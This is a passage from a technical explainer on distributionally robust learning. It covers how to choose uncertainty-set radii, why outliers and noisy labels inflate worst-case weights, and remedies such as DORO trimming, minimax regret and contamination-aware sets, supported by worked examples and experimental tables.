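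The same calculation works for many features. If the two classes are equally common and labels cannot move, the slope of the average loss at $\beta=0$ has size $\lVert\mu_+-\mu_-\rVert/4$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class means. All weights are therefore zero once the radius reaches a quarter of the distance between the means. Suppose each class has 30 independent features of unit variance and there are 20 training cases. A ball that contains the true distribution then needs a radius of at least 6, so the class means would have to be more than 24 standard deviations apart for the robust model to have any nonzero weights.

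### Measurements on real data

In *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning*, Charlie Frogner and colleagues found the same gap. They trained Wasserstein logistic regression on 20 labelled cases from a breast-cancer dataset and varied the radius. The likelihood on test data, which is the probability that the model gives to the correct labels, peaked at a radius of about 1% of the distance between the 20 cases and the test distribution. At a larger radius, still far below that distance, the model's highest confidence on any input had fallen to 50%.

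The team found guarantees no better than a coin toss on almost all their datasets, and loose theory does not explain this. The constants in the Fournier–Guillin formula often inflate the radius, but the team did not use the formula. They computed the distance from each sample to the full dataset and used the smallest radius that covered that distance. A practitioner cannot compute this distance, so they would have to choose a larger radius and accept an even weaker bound.

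The experiment also involved no change in the population. The labelled cases came from the same data as the test distribution, so the ball needed its whole radius to cover the error from the small sample. Covering a real shift as well would require an even larger radius. Frogner and colleagues concluded that the ball admits too many distributions, and proposed using unlabelled data to remove the unrealistic ones.

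### Why the ball need not contain the truth

Another option is to drop the requirement that the ball contain the true distribution. Meeting that requirement bounds the expected value of every possible loss function at once. The learner needs a bound only for the models it might choose, and a much smaller radius is enough for that.

Logistic regression again shows the difference. Suppose $yx$ has a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction. The logistic loss never changes faster than $y\langle\beta,x\rangle$, so its standard deviation is at most $\sigma\lVert\beta\rVert$. In about 95% of large samples, the true expected loss then exceeds the sample average by no more than $1.645\,\sigma\lVert\beta\rVert/\sqrt N$. Robust training adds $\varepsilon\lVert\beta\rVert$ to the average, which covers this error as soon as

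$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

The weights cancel, and the number of features does not appear in the formula for the radius. With $N=100$ and $\sigma=1$, the radius is 0.16, whereas containment in 30 dimensions requires a radius of more than 5.

This calculation holds for weights fixed in advance, but the learner picks the weights after seeing the data. A bound that holds for all weight vectors at once needs a radius of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, or about 0.55 in the example before constants. The radius still grows with the dimension, but quadrupling the data now halves it in any dimension. Kuhn and his co-authors report that two groups have proved the $N^{-1/2}$ rate for linear prediction models in a similar way, by projecting the data onto a single number.

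Guo shows that an uncertainty set can give a valid upper bound on the true loss without containing the true distribution. Guo tested each method on 4,000 simulated portfolio tasks with five assets. A ball around the observed returns, with its radius set by resampling the data, had an average radius of 0.029. It contained the true distribution in none of the tasks, but its worst-case loss was a valid upper bound on the true loss in all of them. A learned ball with a radius of 0.138 contained the true distribution in 95.3% of tasks, and one with a radius of 1.119 always did. The chosen portfolios had practically the same regret, about 0.0033, with all three balls. The containment rates are rough because they rest on an approximate distance, and many of those calculations did not fully converge. The check on the upper bound compared losses directly, so it does not depend on that distance.

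Several analyses give the $N^{-1/2}$ rate, but with different guarantees. In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016), Blanchet, Kang and Murthy call a model parameter plausible if it is optimal for at least one distribution in the ball. They choose the smallest radius at which the true optimal parameter is plausible with, say, 95% confidence. Their profile function gives the least transport cost from the training data to any distribution for which a given parameter is optimal. The radius is the 95% quantile of this function at the true optimal parameter.

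For example, under squared loss, the best estimate for a distribution is its mean, so the uncertainty set needs to include only one distribution with the true mean. The smallest change that gives the sample this mean is to shift every point by the error of the sample mean. The radius therefore only has to cover that error, which in one dimension means $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt N$ for 95% confidence. The shifted sample still consists of isolated points and may look nothing like the true distribution, but it leads to the right estimate. The guarantee applies to the parameter and holds in the limit of large samples.

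Rui Gao instead bounds the loss, in a result that the survey by Kuhn and colleagues summarises. He bounds the true loss of one model by its average training loss plus a term for how strongly the loss varies with the data. He then extends the bound to all models in the class, using a measure of how flexible the class is. The worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball approximates this bound. The guarantee holds for finite samples, but unlike containment it requires a limit on the flexibility of the model class.

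Henry Lam's calibration for reweighting uses a divergence ball whose radius is a constant divided by $N$. For small changes in the weights, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so this radius corresponds to the same $N^{-1/2}$ rate. The constant comes from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Minimising the loss separately for each distribution in the ball gives a range of minimum losses, and the probability that this range covers the true minimum approaches the chosen confidence level as the sample grows. The ball contains no continuous distribution at any radius, so this guarantee cannot come from the ball containing the true distribution. Lam and Qian (2019) point out in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* that the required size can still grow linearly with the number of decision variables when a guarantee must cover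 all decisions together.

The survey also describes Jose Blanchet and Alexander Shapiro's results on how the rate at which the radius shrinks affects robust training. If the radius shrinks faster than $N^{-1/2}$, robust training behaves like ordinary training in large samples, because the random error is much larger than the effect of the ball. At exactly this rate, the ball acts as a regulariser whose effect is comparable to the random error. If the radius shrinks more slowly, the shape of the ball matters more than the random error. The containment radius shrinks more slowly whenever there are more than two dimensions, so the classical rule then leads to this last case.

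### What a small ball leaves unprotected

All these results assume that future cases come from the population that supplied the training data. Under that assumption, a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$ avoids excessive pessimism. It also reduces the loss in average accuracy, because the robust model stays close to the ordinary one, and mild regularisation may even improve average performance. But if the population changes, for example because a hospital's patients become ten years older on average, a larger training sample does not reduce the distance between the old and new distributions.

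Practitioners mostly choose the radius by cross-validation. They train a model at each of several radii on part of the data and keep the radius that does best on the rest. In *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning*, Frogner's team objects that this selects the radius for its effect as a regulariser. Held-out performance peaks at a radius much too small for the ball to contain the true distribution, as it did with the breast-cancer data. For several datasets, the team also found distributions just outside the ball on which the classifier performed poorly.

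The one-feature example shows the limits of this protection. A model trained at a radius of 0.1 has a worst-case loss of $0.11+2.20\,r$ at radius $r$. This exceeds the loss of a coin toss beyond $r=0.27$, so a ball less than three times as large as the one used in training contains distributions on which the model does worse than a coin toss. A model trained at 0.25 keeps its worst-case loss below that of a coin toss until $r=0.37$, but is only 75% confident on ordinary cases.

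The objection is right that doing best on held-out data is no evidence that a model will withstand a shift. But in these tests, an adversary that knows the model's weights chooses the damaging distributions. A natural shift of the same size may do far less harm, and neither the experiment nor the example shows how much less. Cross-validation is a good way to choose the radius for someone who expects no shift, since they want better prediction on the same population.

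### Selecting the radius on held-out data

Lam and Qian give validation a firmer basis. They study decisions that must satisfy a constraint with high confidence, such as keeping the probability of a system failure below a limit. Most methods ensure that every decision they allow satisfies the constraint, even though they use only one, and this makes the safety margin grow with the problem's dimension.

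Their example from robust optimisation uses a set of outcomes instead of a set of distributions. Let $\xi$ be a vector of 100 independent standard normal quantities, and suppose the weighted sum $\langle x,\xi\rangle$ must stay below a limit with 95% probability. A ball of outcomes that contains 95% of the probability has a radius of about 11.2, so the method requires a margin of $11.2\,\lVert x\rVert$. But the weighted sum is normal with standard deviation $\lVert x\rVert$, so a margin of $1.645\,\lVert x\rVert$ is enough, and the method's margin is almost seven times as large as necessary.

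Lam and Qian avoid this by using the fact that a method with one tuning parameter can produce only a narrow family of decisions. As the radius increases from zero, the optimal decision traces a curve, which they call the solution path, and guarantees are needed only along that curve. Their procedure splits the data in two. It uses the first part to compute the optimal decision at each radius on a grid and the second to test these decisions, then selects the best one that passes with the required confidence. They prove that the selected decision satisfies the constraint, with a guarantee that depends only weakly on dimension. In large samples, it is also the least conservative decision in the chosen family.

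Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, shows why testing a path of models takes little held-out data. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the held-out sample has 1,000 cases, then with 95% confidence the true loss of one model exceeds its held-out loss by less than 0.039. For 20 models together the margin is 0.055, however many features or parameters they have. The original containment guarantee would have required a ball that grows rapidly with the number of features.

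If the held-out cases come from the old population, testing on them removes unnecessary conservatism about sampling error but does not determine how large a shift the uncertainty set should cover. Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. This favors settings that protect against a change in the mix of groups, but it requires group labels.

Contaminated training data also put an upper limit on the radius. *Distributionally Robust Learning* considers a training set in which a share $q$ of cases comes from an outlying distribution and the rest from a clean one. With the Wasserstein distance for $p=1$, the outlying distribution is $(1-q)/q$ times as far from this mixture as the clean one. In the monograph's example, the clean values are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 and the outlying values are 1 and 2. At $q=0.2$, the clean distribution is 0.19 from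 the mixture and the outlying one is 0.76, so a radius between the two includes the clean distribution and excludes the outlying one. Choosing the radius this way requires knowing both distributions, which nobody does in practice. The monograph notes that people usually use cross-validation instead, which can take a lot of computing time.

Conformal prediction offers another way to choose an initial radius. Its methods output a list of possible answers, using held-out cases to set a cutoff score that the right answer will meet with a chosen probability. According to *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the correction they make for the number of held-out cases can serve as a first guess for the radius. But this correction controls only one quantile of the scores and does not guarantee that the true distribution lies in the ball.

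### Radii that vary from case to case

A single radius has to serve both calm and turbulent conditions. Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead trained a neural network to predict a radius for each trading day. One part of the system forecasts several possible returns for each stock, and these form the centre of the ball. Another part predicts how wrong the forecast may be. Its training loss pushes the radius towards the 90th percentile of the forecast error and penalises large radii. Later training also accounts for the quality of the investment decisions.

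For portfolio weights $w$ and forecast returns $\hat\mu$, the worst-case expected return over a ball of radius $\rho$ is

$$\langle\hat\mu,w\rangle-\rho\,\lVert w\rVert_2.$$

If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is smallest when all stocks have the same weight. A large enough radius therefore produces an equally weighted portfolio regardless of the forecast, much as it produces a predicted probability of 50% in classification.

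Guo tested the method on 20 large American stocks over 515 trading days. The predicted radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius around the same forecasts, chosen on validation data.

| Method | Average radius | Annual return | Worst month | Average loss on the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted radius | 24.3 | 26.3% | −7.0% | 2.64% |
| Fixed radius, same forecasts | 35.4 | 27.5% | −7.1% | 2.66% |
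| Fixed radius, past returns | 7.9 | 4.6% | −6.0% | 2.12% |
| Forecasts without robustness | none | −25.2% | −17.4% | 4.74% |
| Equal weights | none | 6.9% | −7.3% | 2.18% |

The predicted radius is almost a third smaller, but the annual return is 1.2 points lower and the protection against bad days is almost the same. So there is little sign that cutting the average radius reduced the return lost to robustness. The centre of the ball mattered far more, since using a ball around past returns gave a return of only 4.6%, even with a much smaller radius. One period and 20 stocks are too little data to tell which method is better, especially when the top two are this close.

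The experiment does show why training needs to tie a learned radius to forecast errors. When Guo removed the part of the training loss that does this, the radius collapsed to 1.0 and the annual return fell to −10.6%. Even with that part in place, the radius covered the forecast error on only 75.5% of days, against a target of 90%, because the other training goals favoured smaller radii.

Conformal calibration can correct such a shortfall, and Guo's study of centres and radii applies it. It requires past tasks for which the distance between the predicted and the true distribution is known. For each task, one subtracts the predicted radius from this distance. With 99 past tasks and a target of 95%, one then adds the 95th smallest difference to every new predicted radius. If the new task is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that their order carries no information, the corrected ball contains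 the true distribution with at least 95% probability. Outside simulations the true distribution is unknown, so a user must estimate the distance, and the guarantee weakens if that estimate is too low.

The calibration worked on simulated stock-ordering problems, but it did not lead to better orders. In 25,000 test tasks, the calibrated balls contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.1% for simple balls around the observed demand. Yet their average regret was 1.22, almost twice the simple method's 0.68. The higher regret came from the learned centre, because the radius does not affect the choice of order in this problem. It adds the same amount to the worst-case cost of every order, so it changes only the guarantee, as with the Wasserstein ball in the two-group example. A fixed radius of 26.6 produced exactly the same orders as the calibrated radius of about 10.

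Calibration also breaks down when new tasks stop resembling the old ones, which is when robustness matters most. Guo trained a model to predict the centre and radius of an uncertainty ball from context. On contexts like those in training, the balls contained the true distribution 94.7% of the time. Coverage fell to 76.2% on contexts with unusually high values, and to 19.4% when Guo deliberately gave the model the wrong form. Balls centred on the data itself covered the true distribution 68.9% of the time in that last test, and also had lower regret overall.

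When the distribution changes, whether gradually or suddenly, a radius that adjusts to recent errors works better than a fixed one. In a simulated sequence of 1,500 steps, a fixed calibration covered the true distribution at only 59.3% of the steps and had not recovered by the end. An adaptive rule, which widens the ball after misses and narrows it when misses are rare, covered the true distribution at 94.9% of the steps. It still took 123 observations to recover from an abrupt shift, because it widens the ball only after errors occur.

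## Why does the worst case settle on noisy examples, and can that be prevented?

A model can have a high loss on an example because it fits the example's group poorly or because the example's label is wrong. CVaR and chi-squared DRO set weights from the loss alone, so they raise the weight of both kinds of example. Wrong labels then cause over-pessimism because the uncertainty set contains populations made up largely of mislabeled examples, and the model loses accuracy on ordinary cases by guarding against them. Reducing the set's radius weakens this effect, but it also weakens the protection of real groups.

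### How wrong labels gain weight

Suppose that 4% of the labels in a training set are wrong and that the model has its highest losses on exactly those examples. Ordinary training gives them 4% of the weight. CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$ averages the loss over the tenth of the data with the highest loss, so it gives them 40%. Because CVaR can multiply an example's weight by up to $1/\alpha$, lowering $\alpha$ to protect smaller groups also increases the weight on the mislabeled examples, until at $\alpha=0.04$ the model trains only on them.

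Suppose a model predicts a single constant and is trained with squared loss. The true value is 0 for everyone, but 4% of the training records are mislabeled as 1. Ordinary training gives a prediction of 0.04, with a loss of 0.0016 on the true values. CVaR over the worst tenth gives a prediction of 0.4, with a loss of 0.16, a hundred times as high. The earlier example with groups A and B had the same form, except that the 1s there belonged to a real group.

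Chi-squared DRO has no such fixed cap. It weights each example in proportion to how far its loss exceeds a threshold, so a single extreme outlier can get a very large weight. If the radius is large enough to cover every group with a share of at least $\alpha$, the chi-squared ball also contains every distribution in CVaR's uncertainty set at that $\alpha$, so its worst-case loss is at least as high as CVaR's.

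### Removing noise and adding it back

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether noise explains why DRO often does badly on real data. The experiment used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years, with 5,049 training cases. Race and sex defined four overlapping groups: White, other, male and female. The team compared ordinary training, CVaR and chi-squared DRO on a small neural network.

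On the original data, both DRO methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. But the losses they were minimising fell steadily on both training and test data, so a failure to optimise did not cause the fluctuations.

The team then trained an ordinary model, deleted the 200 cases with the highest loss and started again with a fresh model. Five rounds removed 1,000 cases. On the remaining 4,049, both DRO methods became stable. Zhai (2025) returns to the experiment in the thesis *Contextures* and adds that both methods also became more accurate than ordinary training. Finally, the team flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, while both DRO methods lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

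The flipped labels are better evidence than the deletions, because the team knew those labels were wrong. Zhai and colleagues deleted a fifth of the training data, chosen for its high loss, and concede that they may have removed good cases and missed some outliers. Even a model trained in the ordinary way predicts only about 69% of test cases correctly, so many of the deleted records were probably accurate but described people who did not behave as their features suggested. Such records affect CVaR in the same way as wrong labels, because the model cannot learn to predict them.

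### Dropping the highest losses

The remedy that Zhai and colleagues propose, called DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution $\tilde P$:

$$P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon\tilde P.$$

The goal is a low worst-case loss around the clean distribution $P$, which the learner never sees. DORO considers every way of removing a share $\varepsilon$ from the training distribution and uses the removal that leaves the lowest DRO loss. For a given model, this means removing the examples with the highest losses. A training step therefore works as follows:

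1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the loss on each.
2. Sort the losses and drop the highest share $\varepsilon$.
3. Apply DRO to the rest. For CVaR, this means averaging over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining examples.
4. Adjust the model to lower the result.

With the best settings for the CVaR version on CelebA, each batch held 400 photographs, $\varepsilon$ was 0.005 and $\alpha$ was 0.2. Each step dropped two photographs and averaged the loss over roughly the 80 with the highest losses among the other 398. The dropped examples stay in the training set and count again in later steps if their losses fall below the cutoff.

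In the example with 4% wrong labels, setting $\varepsilon=0.04$ drops them all. Setting it to 0.02 drops only half, and the rest still make up about 20% of the worst tenth. The method needs an $\varepsilon$ no smaller than the true noise level, which is usually unknown, so the team tunes $\varepsilon$.

DORO comes with a guarantee for the clean distribution. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the DORO loss exactly, and let its mean squared loss on clean data be at most $\sigma^2$. Then

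$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\theta;P)-\inf_\theta\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta;P)\ \le\ \frac{2\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

The excess shrinks with the square root of the noise level, and the team proves that no method can improve on this rate under the same assumption. A second theorem shows that if every group has a share of at least $\alpha$, the highest group loss on clean data is at most the larger of three times the DORO loss and $(3\sigma/\alpha)\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$.

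The second theorem's bound is too loose to help with small groups. The smallest group in CelebA, blond men, makes up 0.85% of the training data. With $\varepsilon=0.005$, the bound is at least $25\sigma$. But under any training method, a group with share $\alpha$ has an average loss of at most $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, about $11\sigma$ here. The theorem can improve on that limit only if the noise level is below about a ninth of the smallest group's share. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, also object that these theorems concern the exact minimiser, while the algorithm used in practice has no error bound.

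### What trimming gained

Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. CelebA and CivilComments each had 16 overlapping groups. The CelebA groups combined hair colour with eight attributes such as sex, age and wavy hair. For each method, they chose the $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ that gave the highest worst-group accuracy. All figures are test accuracies in per cent.

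| Method | COMPAS, average | COMPAS, worst | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.3 | 68.8 | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 | 69.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.9 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.6 | 69.2 | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

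On CelebA, CVaR lowers average accuracy by 12.2 points compared with ordinary training, while CVaR with DORO lowers it by only 2.1. The two methods used different values of $\alpha$, 0.1 for CVaR and 0.2 for CVaR with DORO, so the ten-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of DORO's trimming. In a separate comparison with $\alpha$ set to 0.2 for both, plain CVaR reached 95.5% accuracy on average and 49.9% on the worst group. Adding DORO lowered average accuracy by 2.6 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 22.2.

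Trimming therefore helped average accuracy only indirectly. It made mild reweighting effective for the worst group, which removed the need for a smaller $\alpha$ that would have lowered average accuracy more. The chi-squared rows, where both versions used $\alpha=0.25$, show a weaker form of the same trade-off, with average accuracy on CelebA falling by 1.7 points and worst-group accuracy rising by 0.6. This contradicts the paper's summary that DORO consistently improves both.

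On COMPAS, DORO brought both methods less than half a point above ordinary training. On CivilComments, it raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points, but the confidence intervals overlap and each figure is based on five runs.

DORO also made training steadier, though not as steady as ordinary training. On CelebA, adding DORO to CVaR cut the standard deviation of average accuracy across passes through the data from 11.5 to 4.0 points, compared with 0.7 for ordinary training. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points, compared with 8.6 for ordinary training.

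In all these results, the best model from each run was picked using group labels in the validation data, which is awkward for methods whose main appeal is that they work without group labels. When the CelebA model was instead picked by highest average validation accuracy, CVaR with DORO scored 45.4% on the worst group, down from 72.2%, while ordinary training scored 45.8%. Picking by the lowest CVaR or DORO loss did not help either, and ordinary training had the highest worst-group accuracy under all three rules. In 2025, Zhai still called this an open problem and doubted that the many methods developed for DRO make models generalise better when the data shift.

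### When the dropped examples are a minority

DORO may discard examples from the groups it should protect. If the 0.5% of CelebA photographs with the highest losses were all of blond men, trimming them would drop 59% of that group. Trimming 1% ($\varepsilon=0.01$) could drop the whole group.

The experiments give the objection some support. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.2, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose until $\varepsilon$ reached 0.005 and then fell. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. If so, larger values would have begun to drop valid examples, although we can't tell which ones from accuracy alone. On CivilComments, the best setting dropped about 1% of the data, or some 2,700 comments, while the smallest group had only 1,003. Worst-group accuracy still rose, so trimming more examples than the smallest group contains does not have to harm the worst group.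 The effect depends on whether that group's examples have the highest losses.

The constant predictor shows what happens when they do. Suppose the 4% of records that say 1 belong to a real group.

| Method | Prediction | Loss on the 96% | Loss on the 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.92 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| CVaR with DORO, $\varepsilon=0.04$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

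If the 1s are errors, DORO gives a perfect prediction. If they are real, it treats the group even worse than ordinary training does.

No method can tell from the training data alone whether rare high-loss examples are real cases or outliers. The proof that DORO's rate is the best possible rests on a choice between two models. Suppose the first has a loss of 0 on most examples and 1 on a rare 4%, and the second has a loss of 0.2 on everything. If the rare cases are real, CVaR over the worst tenth is 0.4 for the first model and 0.2 for the second. If they are outliers, it is 0 for the first and still 0.2 for the second. The training data are identical in both situations, so any rule for choosing between the models must, in one of them, pick the model whose CVaR is 0.2 higher. DORO with $\varepsilon=0.04$ always picks the first model, which is the wrong choice if the rare cases are real.

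The missing information has to come from another source. Someone can check the labels or record each person's group, or a method can use the geometry of the data, since people in a real group often resemble one another and random errors do not.

### Subtracting the loss that no model can avoid

Some noise remains even when every label is correct. Two hospitals may both keep perfect records while outcomes at one are much harder to predict. DRO then concentrates on the hospital with the higher loss, even if no model could do better there. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose comparing regrets instead. A model's regret on a distribution is its loss there minus the lowest loss that any model in the class could reach. Their method minimises the highest regret:

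$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]-\inf_{\theta'}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta';z)]\Big\},$$

where $z$ stands for an example.

In the paper's example, the task is to estimate a mean under squared loss. The first distribution always gives 0.1. The second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. Only two estimates are available, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution | Worst loss | Worst regret |
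|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO picks 0.6 because its worst loss is lower. Compared with 0.3, this reduces the loss on the second distribution by 0.03 but increases it on the first by 0.21. Minimising regret picks 0.3, because regret subtracts the best available loss on each distribution. This removes the 0.25 of loss on the second distribution that comes from variance no estimate could reduce. If both distributions are equally common, the average loss is 0.165 for 0.3 and 0.255 for 0.6, so in this example minimising regret also reduces how much robustness raises the average loss.

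The contrast is just as clear when the estimate can be any number. DRO gives 0.5, the mean of the noisy distribution, and ignores the other distribution. Minimising regret gives 0.3, halfway between the two means.

Using regret instead of loss does not help when groups conflict but each is easy to predict on its own. In the first two-group example, a constant fitted to either group alone has zero loss, so regret equals loss and both methods predict 0.5.

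Wrong labels are an intermediate case. Over CVaR's uncertainty set, the worst regret of a model is

$$\sup_{\theta'}\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\ell(\theta;z)-\ell(\theta';z)\big),$$

the CVaR of its excess loss over its strongest rival. In the example with 4% wrong records, reweighting can give them any share from 0 to 0.4, and the best constant equals that share. Minimising the worst regret therefore leads to the midpoint, 0.2. The loss on the true values is 0.04, a quarter of CVaR's 0.16 but still 25 times that of ordinary training.

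### When comparing regrets goes wrong

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case, with three models and two distributions, in which DRO makes the better choice. The first model is perfect on one distribution and very poor on the other. The other two models differ only slightly on the first distribution, and the figures below are for a difference of 0.01.

| Model | Loss, first distribution | Loss, second distribution | Worst loss | Worst regret |
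|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimising regret selects the second model, which does 0.01 better than the third on the first distribution but 0.50 worse on the second. DRO selects the third, which almost anyone would prefer. The second and third models both appear to have a large regret on the first distribution because they are compared there with the first model, which nobody would deploy. Agarwal and Zhang note that this can happen in practice when the best models for different distributions vary greatly, perhaps because some have overfitted.

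The algorithm needs a finite list of distributions, each given as weights on the training examples. It first fits an ordinary model to each distribution to estimate the lowest loss reachable there. It then gives all distributions equal weight, fits a model to the mixture, and raises each distribution's weight exponentially with the model's regret, which is how far its loss on that distribution exceeds the estimated lowest loss. After repeating the fitting and reweighting many times, it returns a random choice among the models fitted to the mixtures.

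This can take many fits. With losses between 0 and 1, the optimisation error after $T$ rounds is at most $2B\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal Q|/T}$, where $B$ is the largest weight and $|\mathcal Q|$ the number of distributions. For 20 distributions and weights up to 10, reducing this bound to 0.1 takes about 120,000 fits. Fewer may be enough in practice, but Agarwal and Zhang leave algorithms for large datasets to future work.

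The estimates of the lowest loss can also be wrong. A large network could memorise the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, which would bring the estimate for that group close to zero. Regret on the training data would then nearly equal loss, and the correction for noise would mostly disappear. If a poorly fitted model makes the estimate too high, the method understates the group's regret and neglects the group.

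In theory, minimizing the highest regret has an advantage over DRO when there is enough data. For bounded losses, the fitted model's highest regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of examples $n$. For squared loss and a convex class of models, this gap shrinks like $1/n$. DRO's worst-case loss cannot generally converge that fast, because random noise affects the loss itself more than the difference in loss between two models. Later work has applied the idea of minimizing regret to language-model training.

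### Outliers in a Wasserstein ball

Outliers affect Wasserstein methods through distance. If 1% of records say 1,000 and the rest lie near 0, moving those records back costs about 10 per record on average, so the clean distribution lies outside any ball with a smaller radius. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2021), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, proposed a distance that allows the removal of a share $\varepsilon$ of outliers before anything moves. One version is

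$$W_p^{\varepsilon}(P,Q)=\inf_{P':\ \mathrm{TV}(P',P)\le\varepsilon}W_p(P',Q),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that one would have to reassign to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, the distance to the clean distribution drops from about 10 to zero at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) uses this distance to define the uncertainty set. The set contains the clean distribution even at a small radius, but Li and colleagues argue that it also includes the wrong distributions. As the radius goes to zero, the adversary can still delete a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data, and it deletes the examples with the lowest losses. The objective becomes a variant of CVaR over the remaining $1-\varepsilon$, which gives outliers more weight than ordinary training does, whereas DORO gives them less. The effect in this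 limit is small. With 4% wrong labels and $\varepsilon=0.04$, the share of wrong labels rises from 4% to 4.2%. Li and colleagues' other objection, that the guarantee on excess loss worsens with the number of features, matters more for large models.

Their own method treats outliers in the training data separately from shifts after training, so that the learner can ignore the outliers and withstand the shifts. They study linear predictors with convex losses whose slope is at most $\zeta$, such as the logistic loss, and shifts that change the features but not the labels. As with logistic regression earlier, the worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein ball ($p=1$) of radius $\rho$ is then the original expected loss plus the penalty $\rho\,\zeta\,\lVert w\rVert_*$ on the weight vector $w$.

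The penalty does not depend on the data, so outliers can distort only the expected loss. The algorithm minimises the sum of the two in small steps, and each step requires an average of the feature vectors, weighted by the slope of the loss at each example. Li and colleagues replace this average with a robust estimate of the mean that tolerates a share $\varepsilon$ of arbitrary points. Because the slope is bounded, a wrong label can change an example's weight only by a limited amount.

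The resulting worst-case loss is within a constant times $\sigma\zeta\lVert w^*\rVert\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the optimum, where $w^*$ is the best weight vector and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the features in every direction. The number of features affects how much data the method needs, but not this error. Unlike DORO's guarantee, this one covers the algorithm itself, but it does not extend to neural networks. Too large a radius still flattens the model's predictions, even if the method handles every outlier correctly.

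### Contamination after training

Contamination can also first appear after a model is put into use. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) considers future data in which an unknown share $\varepsilon$ of cases may be anything. The worst case puts that whole share on the most damaging input. If losses have no upper limit, the worst-case loss is infinite for every model, so it cannot be used to rank them.

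Chen and colleagues avoid it by confining the adversary to a bounded region that holds most of the data, which they call the bulk. They score how unusual each example is, then use held-out examples to find a cutoff such that, with high confidence, at least a chosen share of the population falls below it. Within this region $\Xi_0$, the objective is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;z)]+\varepsilon\sup_{z\in\Xi_0}\ell(\theta;z),$$

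where the expectation also covers only cases in the region. They bound the contribution of cases outside it separately.

For CivilComments, they replaced the expectation with the highest group loss, which gives a version of group DRO with an added term for contamination. They trained only a linear classifier on fixed text features. The last column gives the break-even share, calculated as in the earlier comparisons.

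| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.1 | 2.2 | – |
| CVaR | 83.5 | 23.0 | 21% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 79.8 | 24.7 | 29% |
| Group DRO | 77.0 | 45.6 | 22% |
| Group DRO, bulk examples only | 76.8 | 45.3 | 22% |
| Group DRO with contamination term | 82.8 | 51.6 | 11% |

The contamination term raised both accuracies by about six points over group DRO, which halves the break-even share. Restricting the training data to the bulk made no difference by itself, so the gain came from the added term. This is surprising because a term for the highest single loss should be very sensitive to wrong labels, and the filter cannot remove mislabelled comments because it does not use labels. The term may work as a regulariser by penalising very confident mistakes, but the result is not evidence that the method handles label noise. Average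 accuracy is still 6.3 points lower than with ordinary training.

Chen and colleagues also predicted house prices in California, training on the eastern half of the data and testing on the western fifth. Their method had a mean error of about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for Wasserstein DRO and $127,000 for ordinary training. The gain could come from both the protection against contamination and the smoother model of the data at the centre of their set.

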